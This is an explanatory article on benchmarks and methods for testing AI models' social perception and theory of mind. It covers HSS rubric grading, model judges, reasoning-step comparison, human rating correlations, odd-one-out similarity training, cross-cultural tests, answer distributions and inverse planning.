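Researchers have already published adult scores for some psychological tests, so people testing a model don't have to rely on a handful of annotators for a human baseline. One such test that uses pictures is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues revised in 2001. It has 36 photographs, each showing only the area around a person's eyes, and test-takers choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In the 2001 study, 122 adults from the general population averaged 26.2 correct answers, or about 73%.

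Here too, the reference answers come from agreement among judges. Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested the words on groups of eight judges and required at least five to prefer the intended one. Nobody recorded what the people in the photographs felt, so a score above the adult average means choosing the word most judges preferred more often than the average adult does. It doesn't necessarily mean being better at recognizing what those people felt.

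*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) compared GPT-4o with human participants on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and on a newer version with more racially diverse faces. GPT-4o did better than people when the faces were upright and worse when they were upside down. Published norms cover only the upright photographs, so the upside-down comparison required new participants. New photographs would also be useful, because the original ones have circulated with their answers for more than two decades and may be in a model's training data.

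## Free answers graded against a rubric

A free-answer question requires the model to find what matters in the scene and put it into words, without a list of options to narrow down. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, by contrast, a person who can't name the expression in a photograph can still rule out the words that clearly don't fit. Free answers are also harder to grade. "She's upset", "she's hurt that he forgot" and "she wants him to leave" might all describe the same woman, and someone has to decide which to accept.

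A rubric lists the criteria that an answer must meet. A person or a model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) marks each criterion as met or unmet. Graders who have only a reference answer must decide each time how closely an answer has to match it, whereas a rubric settles most of this in advance.

### One question, two criteria

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (HSS), the October 2026 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, pairs a clip of people at work with the question of why a woman in a dark apron takes objects from the others. According to the reference answer, she is checking quality, taking each piece, examining it closely and giving it back.

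OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered this question in two ways. After a single pass through the clip, it wrote that she examines the pieces and hands them back. When it could also use tools to extract and enlarge frames, it wrote that she was an inspector or supervisor checking the workers' pieces, and left out the return. In effect, the rubric graded the answers like this:

| Criterion | Single pass | With tools |
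|---|---|---|
| She is inspecting the pieces | Met | Met |
| She gives each piece back | Met | Not met |
| Result under HSS rules | Correct | Wrong |

The second answer gives a reason, which is all the question required, and many people would accept it. The return matters because it separates inspecting the pieces from collecting them. GPT-6 Astra probably missed the return, since its first draft described the woman as "inspecting and gathering their output". But the grade alone doesn't show whether a model missed the return or saw it and left it out as unimportant.

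### Questions people answer at a glance

HSS tests models on conclusions that people easily draw from a scene. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, built it with Elorian, a start-up. Elorian has a commercial interest in showing that existing models are weak at this. It released its own visual-reasoning model about a week after announcing the benchmark, according to gen-ai.news' *Elorian’s first AI model wants to reason with images* (2026).

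Only 110 of the 522 tasks are social. The others include questions such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf or what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming. Of the social tasks, 51 test theory of mind and 59 test roles, norms and power. In one, the model must explain why a man in green isn't crossing an empty road; he has stopped to photograph a marching band. In another, shown in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the model must decide whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew. The open access panels suggest they are crew, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "visitors" on each of three attempts.

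Annotators chose images and clips from public collections and wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric for each. They had to avoid questions that required special expertise, and questions that a sharper close-up would answer, since those would test only eyesight. Each task then went through three rounds of review, and a single objection could send it back or remove it. Of 3,466 tasks, 1,164 passed the first round, 559 the second and 522 the third. Most tasks rejected in the first round had answers that were plainly visible or that reviewers couldn't agree on.

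The final set has 288 images and 234 videos, with a median length of 76 seconds. Twenty annotators answered the tasks in their own words, as did 25 models from eight companies. Each model normally had three attempts, and its score is the average. The table shows each company's best model. The last column follows from the other two:

| | All 522 tasks | 110 social tasks | Other 412 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
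| People | 93.1% | 89.1% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 44.6% | 34.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 41.6% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 37.4% | 25.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 33.0% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.3-flash (Zhipu) | 26.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.5% | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-flash (Xiaomi) | 25.4% | 12.1% | 29.0% |
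| GPT-6 Astra without the image or video | 6.6% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

On social tasks, GPT-6 Astra was 43 points behind people. Its social score is based on only 110 tasks and has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so it may not be better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on these questions. The margin on the human score is about six points. Filtering out tasks that reviewers disagreed on must have raised the human score too, but even if it added ten points, the gap would still exceed 30. People said they were unsure about 63 of the 522 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right, so they knew more than they thought they did.

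Social understanding was the weakest of the four domains for 21 of the 25 models. The models averaged 24.4% on it and 34.1% on the other three. Part of this difference arises because more of the social tasks are videos (three quarters, compared with 37% of the others), and models averaged 7.3 points lower on videos than on images. The larger share of videos would explain about three points of the ten-point difference, and probably less, because the difficult social tasks themselves lower the average for videos.

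Three of the four exceptions are Google's Flash models, which received each clip as a video file, while most of the other models received sampled frames. The video files might have helped, but Meta's two models also received them and did worst on social tasks.

Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard site, has since added Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By 22 October 2026, the model ranked first with 55.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra by less than the margin of error and about 38 points behind people. This overall score doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon is any better on the social tasks.

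### Could a model guess the answers?

The blind score of 6.6% is low partly because the test instructions told GPT-6 Astra to say when it didn't have enough information, and not to guess.

GPT-6 Astra often guessed anyway, mostly on questions with two possible answers. For example, it correctly answered whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat on only one of three blind attempts. It passed 67 tasks on at least one blind attempt, but only four on all three. The claim in Elorian's announcement that a model can't pass by guessing is therefore slightly too strong. Still, guessing could explain much of the 53.6% only if a prompt that demanded a guess raised the blind score several times over.

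### More frames, more reasoning, another look

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when given more frames from each video. On the 234 clips, it scored 33.8% with ten frames, 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500. Three other models improved by six to nine points between ten and 500 frames, too little to rule out chance.

More reasoning before answering also helped GPT-6 Astra, most of all on social tasks. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increased its score on these by 15.5 points, from 29% to 45% on theory of mind and from 32% to 47% on roles and norms. The same change raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 3.6 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.9. Guo and colleagues conclude that these tasks don't mainly require deliberation, since people answer them intuitively. That fits two of the three models, but it is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's steady improvement on theory of mind.

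The largest gains came from letting models inspect the material again. Guo and colleagues ran four models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that allow a model to write and run commands. A model could use them to crop a face, enlarge it or extract more frames from a few seconds of video. This comparison covered 388 of the tasks:

| Model and program | Single pass | With tools | Change on social tasks |
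|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | +9.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | +22.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | +6.9 points |

In one task, a model has to say which rugby team probably won. On a single pass, Claude Opus 5 chose the team in red and black because it interpreted a kneeling player in white as defeated. With tools, it extracted up to eight frames per second from the seconds after the final whistle. These showed several players in white raising their arms, and the model correctly changed its answer to the white team.

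Besides looking again, the two Claude models reasoned much more. They typically took 57 to 72 steps per task and used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as before, so some of their improvement may come from the extra reasoning. The tools can also do harm, as they did with the woman in the apron. GPT-6 Astra sampled the right seconds of that clip, at up to four frames per second, but used its last revision to improve the description of her job without correcting its account of what she did.

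### What the models got wrong

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 name the main cause of each of 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 of the models. The commonest causes in the social tasks were:

| Cause | Theory of mind | Roles and norms | All HSS tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive cue | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Misread an intention, feeling or relationship | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 22% | 40% | 20% |
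| Misread a movement or the order of events | 12% | 5% | 8% |

If these labels are right, fewer than a quarter of the theory-of-mind errors came from misinterpreting what someone was thinking. More often, the model lacked the evidence it needed to work that out. This would explain why looking again helps the model so much. It also suggests that the rule against testing eyesight only partly worked, since a question can require social reasoning and still depend on a small visual detail.

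The labels are less certain than the percentages make them look. Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and most of the model answers are short. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that the man in green was accompanying the parade. This doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the phone in his hands, or detected it but treated taking pictures as compatible with being in the parade.

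The experiment with tools gives another reason for doubt. Across the four models, errors that Claude Opus 5 attributed to a missed cue fell from 154 to 110, and those it attributed to a misread intention, feeling or relationship fell from 49 to 35, a 29% drop in each case. If the second group were purely failures to understand people, a closer look should have helped less. Some of the models had probably misread a person's intention because they had missed something the person did.

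Vision is also a weak point outside social questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Across all 18 models, 73% of the remaining wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

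### Would other graders reach the same result?

Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers. It received the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the model's answer, but not the image or video, so it couldn't overrule the annotators about what happened. Its instructions were to give credit only when an answer stated what a criterion required, and to give none for a hedge, a near miss or a contradictory alternative.

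To check Claude Opus 5's grading, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash regrade the answers of five models. All three judges gave the same verdict on 95.2% of the answers and ranked the five models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Terra was the strictest and gave GPT-6 Astra 50.8%, compared with 53.8% from Claude Opus 5 and 54.2% from Gemini 3.6 Flash. The judges showed no clear favouritism towards their own company's models. After adjusting for each judge's overall leniency, Claude Opus 5 scored itself 0.4 points lower than expected and scored Claude Fable 5 higher than expected by 1.1 points.

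This makes it unlikely that the choice of judge created the 40-point gap. It doesn't show that the rubrics are right, because all three judges used the same ones. If a rubric requires an unimportant detail, judges that apply it correctly will all mark down an answer that omits it. Comparing the judges' scores with scores from people who had watched the clips would test the rubrics better than adding a fourth model as a judge.

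Requiring an answer to meet every criterion widens the gap between people and models on some tasks. Suppose a person meets each criterion 95% of the time and a model 70% of the time, independently. They will be 25 points apart on tasks with one criterion but 41 points apart on tasks with two, where the person passes 90% and the model 49%. But 71.5% of HSS tasks have only one criterion, and the other 149 have more. If GPT-6 Astra failed half of those 149 and met half the criteria on each one it failed, partial credit would raise its overall score by only about seven points, and people's scores would rise somewhat too. The effect may be slightly larger on social tasks, which average 1.5 criteria versus 1.4 for the rest.

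Longer answers don't explain the ranking either, since GPT-6 Astra's averaged 40 tokens and those of the Claude models between about 290 and 460.

The videos have no sound or transcript, so HSS only measures what a model can infer from how people look and move. It doesn't measure whether a model can hear sarcasm or follow a conversation. The gap could be smaller or larger on the same clips with sound.

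The reference answers also record only what annotators concluded. In one photograph of a meeting, the task is to find the person paying the least attention. GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera, but the reference answer is a woman looking down, who might have been taking notes. Guo and colleagues say that theory-of-mind scores measure agreement with their annotators, and that agreement within a narrow group doesn't make a conclusion universal. The twenty people who took the test agreed with the reference answers on 98 of the 110 social tasks (89%), so such cases can't account for most of the models' errors. But these cases make it unclear whether a score of 100% would reflect better social judgment than a score of 89%.

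### Grading the reasoning

An HSS rubric checks what a model concludes and, sometimes, one or two facts behind the conclusion. PsycheMME went a little further by discounting correct answers with poor explanations. *Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared each step of a model's reasoning with the steps a person had written down.

For each of 1,486 multiple-choice questions about 272 one-minute clips from Social-IQ 2.0, a participant listed the evidence that led to the answer, in about four steps on average. The participant also labelled each step as visual, verbal or vocal (tone of voice), and noted whether it relied on knowledge from outside the clip. About half the steps did. For example, a viewer can see a man raise his arm in the video, but needs outside knowledge to recognise the gesture as a high five.

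People chose the right answer 85.3% of the time. The best of the seven models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, managed 74.4%, and GPT-4o 71.0%. The models' reasoning overlapped much less with people's. To measure the overlap, software converted every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each step a model had written, it found the most similar step in the person's list, then averaged these best matches:

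similarity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(eᵢ, hⱼ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the model's steps, the h's are the person's steps, and sim is close to 1 when two steps mean nearly the same thing. No model reached 0.5. Models also mentioned fewer than 22% of the emotions people mentioned.

The formula averages only over the steps the model wrote, not those it left out, so a model that writes one vague step, such as "the woman is upset", can score well if the person's list contains something similar. This may be why Video-ChatGPT, an older open model, had the highest step similarity in most settings, even though it was far less accurate than most of the others and human raters put its reasoning among the worst. The maximum score of 1 is also unrealistic, because a model would have to reproduce one participant's reasoning, and another participant who watched the same clip might well have cited different evidence.

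The models made up some of their evidence. After describing a woman's dissatisfied face, LongVA, which doesn't process sound, cited her "tone suggesting frustration" as if it had heard the tone rather than inferred it from the picture. The HSS judge reads only the text, so it might accept this as support. Mathur and colleagues add that people's written reasoning, like a model's, may not fully capture why they reached a conclusion.

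### Grading a description

Researchers can also ask models for a description instead of an answer. In *Social Caption*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) had ten models describe 50 clips from Social-IQ 2.0, first in general and then with a particular question in mind. Two people watched each clip and rated each description from 1 to 5 on six scales, for a total between 6 and 30. For the general descriptions, the scales covered the setting, the individuals, the topic and relationships, the emotional and power dynamics, the amount of detail, and how well the model had followed its instructions.

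Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 26.1 points for its general descriptions and 25.9 for those written with a question in mind. It also had the highest multiple-choice accuracy, but further down the list the two kinds of test could disagree badly:

| | Multiple choice, with transcript | General description | Description for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70.0% | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.4% | 14.8 | 8.9 |

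Qwen2.5-Omni did nearly as well as Qwen2.5-VL on multiple-choice questions but fell behind when it had to describe what was happening. Its design for fast, streamed replies may have hurt its descriptions. The multiple-choice scores were also a poor guide to the models' ability, because Qwen2-7B, a language model given only the transcript, scored 64.6%.

A high total doesn't necessarily mean good social judgment. Only one of the six scales for general descriptions specifically covers emotions and power, and a model can earn points on the others by describing the room carefully and following instructions. An HSS rubric is narrower, but it is harder to score well on through general competence alone.

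Ratings on a scale also leave a judge more freedom than a yes-or-no criterion. The three model judges in *Social Caption* mostly gave higher scores than people did and mildly favoured their own descriptions. InternVL3-8B gave its own general descriptions 29.6 out of 30, the best score of any small model. People gave them 21.8 and preferred those of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2. InternVL3-8B also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a perfect 30, so a better model could not score higher. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend using the judges' scores mainly to compare models.

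They report that the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They measured this with a binary F1 score, which sorts ratings into two classes and can be high just because most ratings fall into the same class. If people rated 85% of descriptions as good, a judge that called every description good would score 92%.

The judges did pass a basic check. They gave low ratings when Mathur and colleagues paired descriptions with unrelated videos, so they weren't approving everything. But a description of the wrong video is easy to spot. A harder check would keep the right video and change one detail in the description, such as which of two people is angry, to see whether the rating falls.

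## Social judgments without a single correct answer

Testers can write a rubric only for questions whose answers people agree on, and in Humanity's Sixth Sense a single reviewer's objection could remove a task. Many everyday social judgments would fail such a review. Suppose ten people watch two neighbours talking over a fence and rate how friendly the exchange looks, from 0 to 100. Their ratings might range from 35 to 80 even if nobody misread the scene, because friendliness comes in degrees and people judge it against their own experience with neighbours.

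Accuracy is a poor measure for social judgments without a single correct answer. To mark answers right or wrong, a tester has to choose a cutoff on the rating scale, such as 50. If ten people's ratings average 55, a model that answers 49 is marked wrong and one that answers 100 is marked right, although 49 is much closer to the average. Researchers can avoid the cutoff by checking how well a model predicts people's average ratings, or whether the model and people find the same clips similar.

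### Predicting the average rating

*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated 234 film clips, each about ten seconds long, on 136 features ranging from crying to moral righteousness. Ten people rated each feature of each clip on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". GPT-4.1 received eight frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. It rated every clip five times, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

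They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship:

| Ratings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with the average of the others | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 with the average of ten people | 0.74 |
| Five people's average with another five's | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 predicted the average viewer's ratings better than a single viewer did, but the comparison favors the model. One person's ratings include slips and personal quirks, while averaging five attempts smooths out some of the model's. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rated every clip 20 points too high would get the same score.

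Agreement ranged across features from 0.93 for crying to 0.27 for ignoring someone. On ignoring, a single person did considerably better than the model. Crying is visible in one frame, but ignoring someone means failing to respond over several seconds, which eight stills may not show.

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 here, because an average of ten ratings depends partly on which ten people gave them. If the average ratings from two groups of five people correlate at 0.81, the highest possible correlation with an average of ten is roughly 0.95 by the standard formulas. GPT-4.1 was well below this limit, which is called the noise ceiling.

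Models did worse when they had to follow a whole film. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people watched three cartoons and moved a joystick to show how positive the film felt or how strongly the characters' mental states came across. Three open models rated the films frame by frame, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 for how positive the film felt and 0.27 for mental states. The models saw each frame without the story before it, which must explain some of the shortfall. Adding descriptions of the preceding seconds helped two of them in some conditions. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

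Many vision models only convert a picture or clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so they can't give a rating. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 image, video and language models by fitting a formula that turned each model's embeddings into ratings. They fitted it on 200 three-second clips of everyday social actions and tested it on 50 others. The language models received one-sentence, human-written captions instead of the clips.

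An image model came closest to people's ratings of how large the scene was, how far apart the people stood and whether they faced each other. A language model came closest on every social and action rating. For example, one version of the image model CLIP reached 0.78 on whether people were facing each other but only 0.32 on whether they were acting jointly. One of the caption models reached 0.54 on facing and 0.71 on joint action.

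The caption models had an advantage because the people who wrote the captions had been asked to describe "actions and interactions", and so had already done part of the social judgment. The comparison also included 348 image models but only eight video models. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that most of the vision models matched people's social judgments better once they had simple information about the position of bodies in three dimensions, so some of what they lacked may be fairly basic.

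### Choosing the odd one out

Ratings cover only what researchers thought to ask about. In an odd-one-out task, a person instead watches three clips and picks the one least like the others, for whatever reason seems natural. This implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Over many choices, researchers can calculate how often people kept two clips together when both appeared in a trio. These proportions form a similarity map, in which clips are closer the more often people kept them together.

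A simple formula connects the map to the choices. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, used it for photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They described each item by a list of numbers, none below zero, that say how strongly it has various properties. The similarity S of two items is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For items i, j and k:

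P(k is the odd one out) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) ÷ [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose there are only two properties, affection and food. A clip of a father feeding a baby scores 1.5 on affection and 1 on food, a clip of a couple hugging scores 1 and 0, and a clip of two cooks chopping vegetables scores 0 and 1:

| Pair kept together | Similarity S | exp(S) | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
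| Father and couple | 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.5 | 4.48 | Cooks | 55% |
| Father and cooks | 1.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 2.72 | Couple | 33% |
| Couple and cooks | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | 1.00 | Father | 12% |

Software finds the numbers that make people's actual choices most probable. Researchers then identify each property by working out what the items with high numbers for it have in common. Zheng and colleagues obtained 49 properties from about 1.45 million choices.

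The formula allows for disagreement. The third of viewers who reject the couple paid more attention to food than to affection, which isn't a mistake. But the formula doesn't show whether individual viewers waver between the two or whether some consistently notice food and others affection.

If a model must name one clip in this example, its best choice is the cooks, which will be right 55% of the time. To estimate such a ceiling for real data, Zheng and colleagues collected about 25 answers for each of 1,000 trios and kept the 614 trios with at least 20 usable answers. The most common choice received 67.3% of the answers on average, which sets the ceiling. Their model predicted 63.7% of the answers, 89% of the way from guessing (33.3%) to the ceiling.

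### Training video models on people's choices

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, applied the task to the 250 clips from the earlier comparison. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 participants, who were told to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. For each model, they compared the distances between its embeddings of 50 test clips with people's similarity map. Each model's score is the squared rank correlation between the two, roughly the share of the variation in people's map that the model accounts for.

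Before any training on these judgments, none of the vision models matched MPNet, a language model that received captions:

| Model | Before training | After training | Share of the ceiling after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.087 | 0.172 | 81% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video) | 0.058 | 0.165 | 77% |
| TimeSformer (video) | 0.102 | 0.162 | 76% |
| CLIP (images) | 0.127 | 0.156 | 73% |
| VideoMAE (video) | 0.087 | 0.124 | 58% |
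| X3D-M (best untrained video model) | 0.124 | Not trained | |
| MPNet (captions) | 0.134 | Not trained | |
| Noise ceiling | 0.213 | 0.213 | |

Training adjusted less than 2% of each model's parameters. For each judgment, it penalised the model unless the two clips people had kept together were closer than the odd one out by a margin of 0.2:

penalty = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

Here d is the distance between two clips, i and j are the pair kept together, and k is the odd one out. If the pair is 0.5 apart and the odd one out is 0.6 away, the order is right but the margin is too small, so the penalty is 0.1. Periodically, a second term compared the distances among 24 clips at once with those in people's map.

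Four of the five trained models overtook the caption model. They clearly improved on their own starting points, but their lead over the caption model is less certain. V-JEPA 2.1's 95% interval after training, 0.109 to 0.216, includes the caption model's 0.134. On the task of picking the odd clip, V-JEPA 2 matched 71.7% of the human judgments in the test set after training and the caption model matched 70.4%, a difference of about five out of 368.

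The ceiling is also lower than it would be with more data. Garcia and Isik estimated it by splitting the votes on each pair into two random halves, measuring how well the halves agreed, and correcting for the smaller number of votes in each half. The 368 test judgments cover 637 pairs of clips, with fewer than two votes per pair on average. The ceiling of 0.213 therefore reflects the small number of votes as well as real disagreement, and a model that reaches 81% of it might be much further from matching a map based on more votes.

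Garcia and Isik tested whether the video models had merely learned the information a caption would contain. They trained V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way, but on MPNet's similarities instead of people's. It reached only 0.123, so people's choices contained something that the captions lacked, though that part was small. The variation explained by V-JEPA 2.1 but not by captions rose from 0.02 to 0.04, while the variation explained by both rose from 0.03 to 0.11.

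Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. On PHASE, the animations in which two shapes are friendly, neutral or adversarial, V-JEPA 2.1 improved from 55% to 81%, close to the roughly 83% agreement among people. Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, but they first trained a simple classifier on the model's embeddings of 400 labelled PHASE animations, so the model didn't make these judgments unaided. The embeddings also became more useful for predicting how positive or energetic an interaction looked and how much one person seemed to dominate it, but slightly less useful for predicting whether people were communicating.

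The models' match with human judgments may depend partly on activities rather than relationships. The 250 clips include 21 labelled as crying and 18 each as laughing, drumming and brushing. Someone told to focus on what people are doing would probably keep two drumming clips together whether the drummers were friends or rivals. The trained models also can't explain why two clips belong together, because they produce embeddings rather than answers.

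A multimodal model that accepts instructions can take the odd-one-out test directly. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) describes such a test with emotional videos, but the researchers calculated the human choices from existing ratings instead of asking people to choose. This calculation always gives the same odd one out for a given trio of clips, so it leaves out the disagreement that people's actual choices would have shown.

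### Cultures described by a model

The participants in Garcia and Isik's study came from a US university's research platform and were 19.5 years old on average, so they may agree on a scene that people elsewhere would interpret differently. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) presents CulturalToM-VQA, which is intended to test models on a wider range of settings.

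It uses 394 photographs. Of these, 221 come from a collection of emotional scenes found on the web, and 173 from two collections that native speakers and cultural experts in many countries helped to build. GPT-4.1 received each photograph with a short summary by a human expert and described the feelings, beliefs and customs it identified. It then wrote four-option questions on six subjects, including emotions, false beliefs, irony and breaches of social norms. Automatic checks and two annotators, who had backgrounds in cultural studies and 40 hours of preparation, reduced 7,092 draft questions to 5,095.

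Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten open models released between 2023 and 2025. With a plain prompt, they scored from 15.8% (Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) to 93.9% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The majority answer of three people was right on 98.3% of 481 sampled questions. False beliefs were the hardest subject for the models, with scores between 19% and 83%.

A blind test shows how little the top score reveals about understanding the pictures:

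| Source of the pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| CVQA | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| FindingEmo | 90.5% | 92.9% |

Al Nazi and colleagues trace this to the review, in which annotators removed questions that showed people in an undignified light, to avoid stereotypes. The remaining reference answers therefore tend to be pleasant. One question is about what a group of children feel, and the options are disappointment, nervousness, confusion and happiness at being together. Three Qwen models chose happiness without seeing the picture, while a person said the question couldn't be answered.

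Better distractors would make the answers harder to guess, but they wouldn't make the benchmark represent the cultures in the photographs. GPT-4.1 selected the customs relevant to each picture and inferred what they implied about people's minds. The annotators could reject stereotypes, but they couldn't supply questions that GPT-4.1 had not generated. Two people also couldn't learn the social norms of dozens of countries in 40 hours. The human score of 98.3% shows that three raters nearly always agreed with the reference answers, but it doesn't show that people from the places pictured would agree with them.

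Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that a "correct" answer is a consensus between experts and a model, not an absolute truth about how people in a culture live. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model's answers match that consensus. Testing whether a model understands how people in Nigeria, for example, see a Nigerian scene would require people there to write and answer the questions. Comparisons between countries also need more pictures. Al Nazi and colleagues report lower scores for some models on Argentina and Russia, but these comparisons rest on 83 pictures from a collection that covers 30 countries.

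### Consensus or the spread of answers

There are good reasons to settle on one answer even when some people disagree. A single answer is easy to grade, and it filters out the mistakes of people who weren't paying attention. For something as concrete as crying, it loses hardly any information. An assistant deciding whether to interrupt a conversation must also act on one interpretation.

Relying on consensus can discard genuine differences in judgment along with mistakes. Before averaging the ratings of the cartoons, Huang and colleagues dropped the one-fifth of raters who agreed least with the others. Some of these people had probably lost concentration, but others may have interpreted the cartoons differently. The problem is more serious for moral questions such as the dilemmas in SocialReasonBench, where the option most players chose counts as correct.

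People can agree on a social judgment and still be wrong. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell if two people are friends or strangers, a question with a known answer. The best models were right 66.7% of the time, about as often as a crowd of human raters. If the crowd's opinion had served as the reference answer, many of the reference answers would have been wrong.

An average rating also hides how much viewers disagreed. Two clips might both average 50 for friendliness, one because everybody found it neutral and the other because half the viewers saw affectionate teasing and half saw bullying. A model that predicts 50 for both gets a perfect score but misses the most important fact about the second clip, which is that viewers disagreed about what they saw.

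The alternative is to score a model on how well it predicts the whole spread of answers. Suppose 60% of viewers call an exchange friendly, 30% neutral and 10% hostile, and two models estimate these shares:

| | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Majority answer | Share misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 60% | 30% | 10% | Friendly | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | Right | 40% |
| Model B | 55% | 30% | 15% | Right | 5% |

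The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the viewers'. The models have the same accuracy, but only Model B's shares reflect some disagreement among people. This matters especially when researchers want to use a model in place of human viewers, which *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) evaluates for short videos.

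Measuring the spread of answers takes many more people. With ten viewers, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points, and even with 100 viewers it is about ten. Testers can get the model's estimate either by asking it to predict the shares or by asking for its own answer many times and counting the results. The second method measures how much the model's answers vary, which may differ from how much people's answers vary.

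The spread of answers also depends on who is asked. If everyone in one country calls a gesture friendly and everyone in another calls it rude, pooling equal numbers from each gives an even split that describes neither country. Testers can avoid this by reporting the groups separately. They can also ask some people twice to measure how much of the disagreement comes from individuals changing their minds. They should publish every individual answer, because readers cannot work out the spread from the majority answer alone.

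## How models reached human scores on the household tests

Questions in the simulated household tests have one clearly better answer, and AI systems have reached human scores on them. Early models scored far below people. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, the MMToM-QA text and eight frames from each video, it scored 44.0% on two-option questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the first MuMA-ToM experiment, by Shi and colleagues, the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4% on three-option questions.

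By October 2026, the best system scored over 94% on both tests. It was a model inside a reasoning scaffold, a program that splits a question into steps, calls a model for some of them and combines the results. Most of these scaffolds rely on inverse planning.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and a belief and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what a person did and works back to the goals and beliefs that best explain it, on the assumption that the person was acting to reach the goal. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

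P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of that goal and belief before the person does anything. The second is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so an observer calculates the right-hand side for each explanation and divides each result by the total.

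Take Emily, who walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes one cabinet, and heads for another. Does she want a cupcake or a wine glass? With made-up likelihoods, the calculation could look like this:

| What Emily does | If she wants a cupcake | If she wants a wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Walks past the wine glass | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opens the sixth cabinet | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Heads for the fourth cabinet | 0.2 | 0.2 |
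| All three (product) | 0.036 | 0.004 |

If both goals were equally likely initially, the probability that Emily wants a cupcake is 0.036 ÷ 0.040, or 90%. Her search of the cabinets doesn't change this, because someone who had overlooked the glass would search them too. An observer who didn't notice Emily walking past the glass would therefore put each goal at 50%, however well they reasoned.

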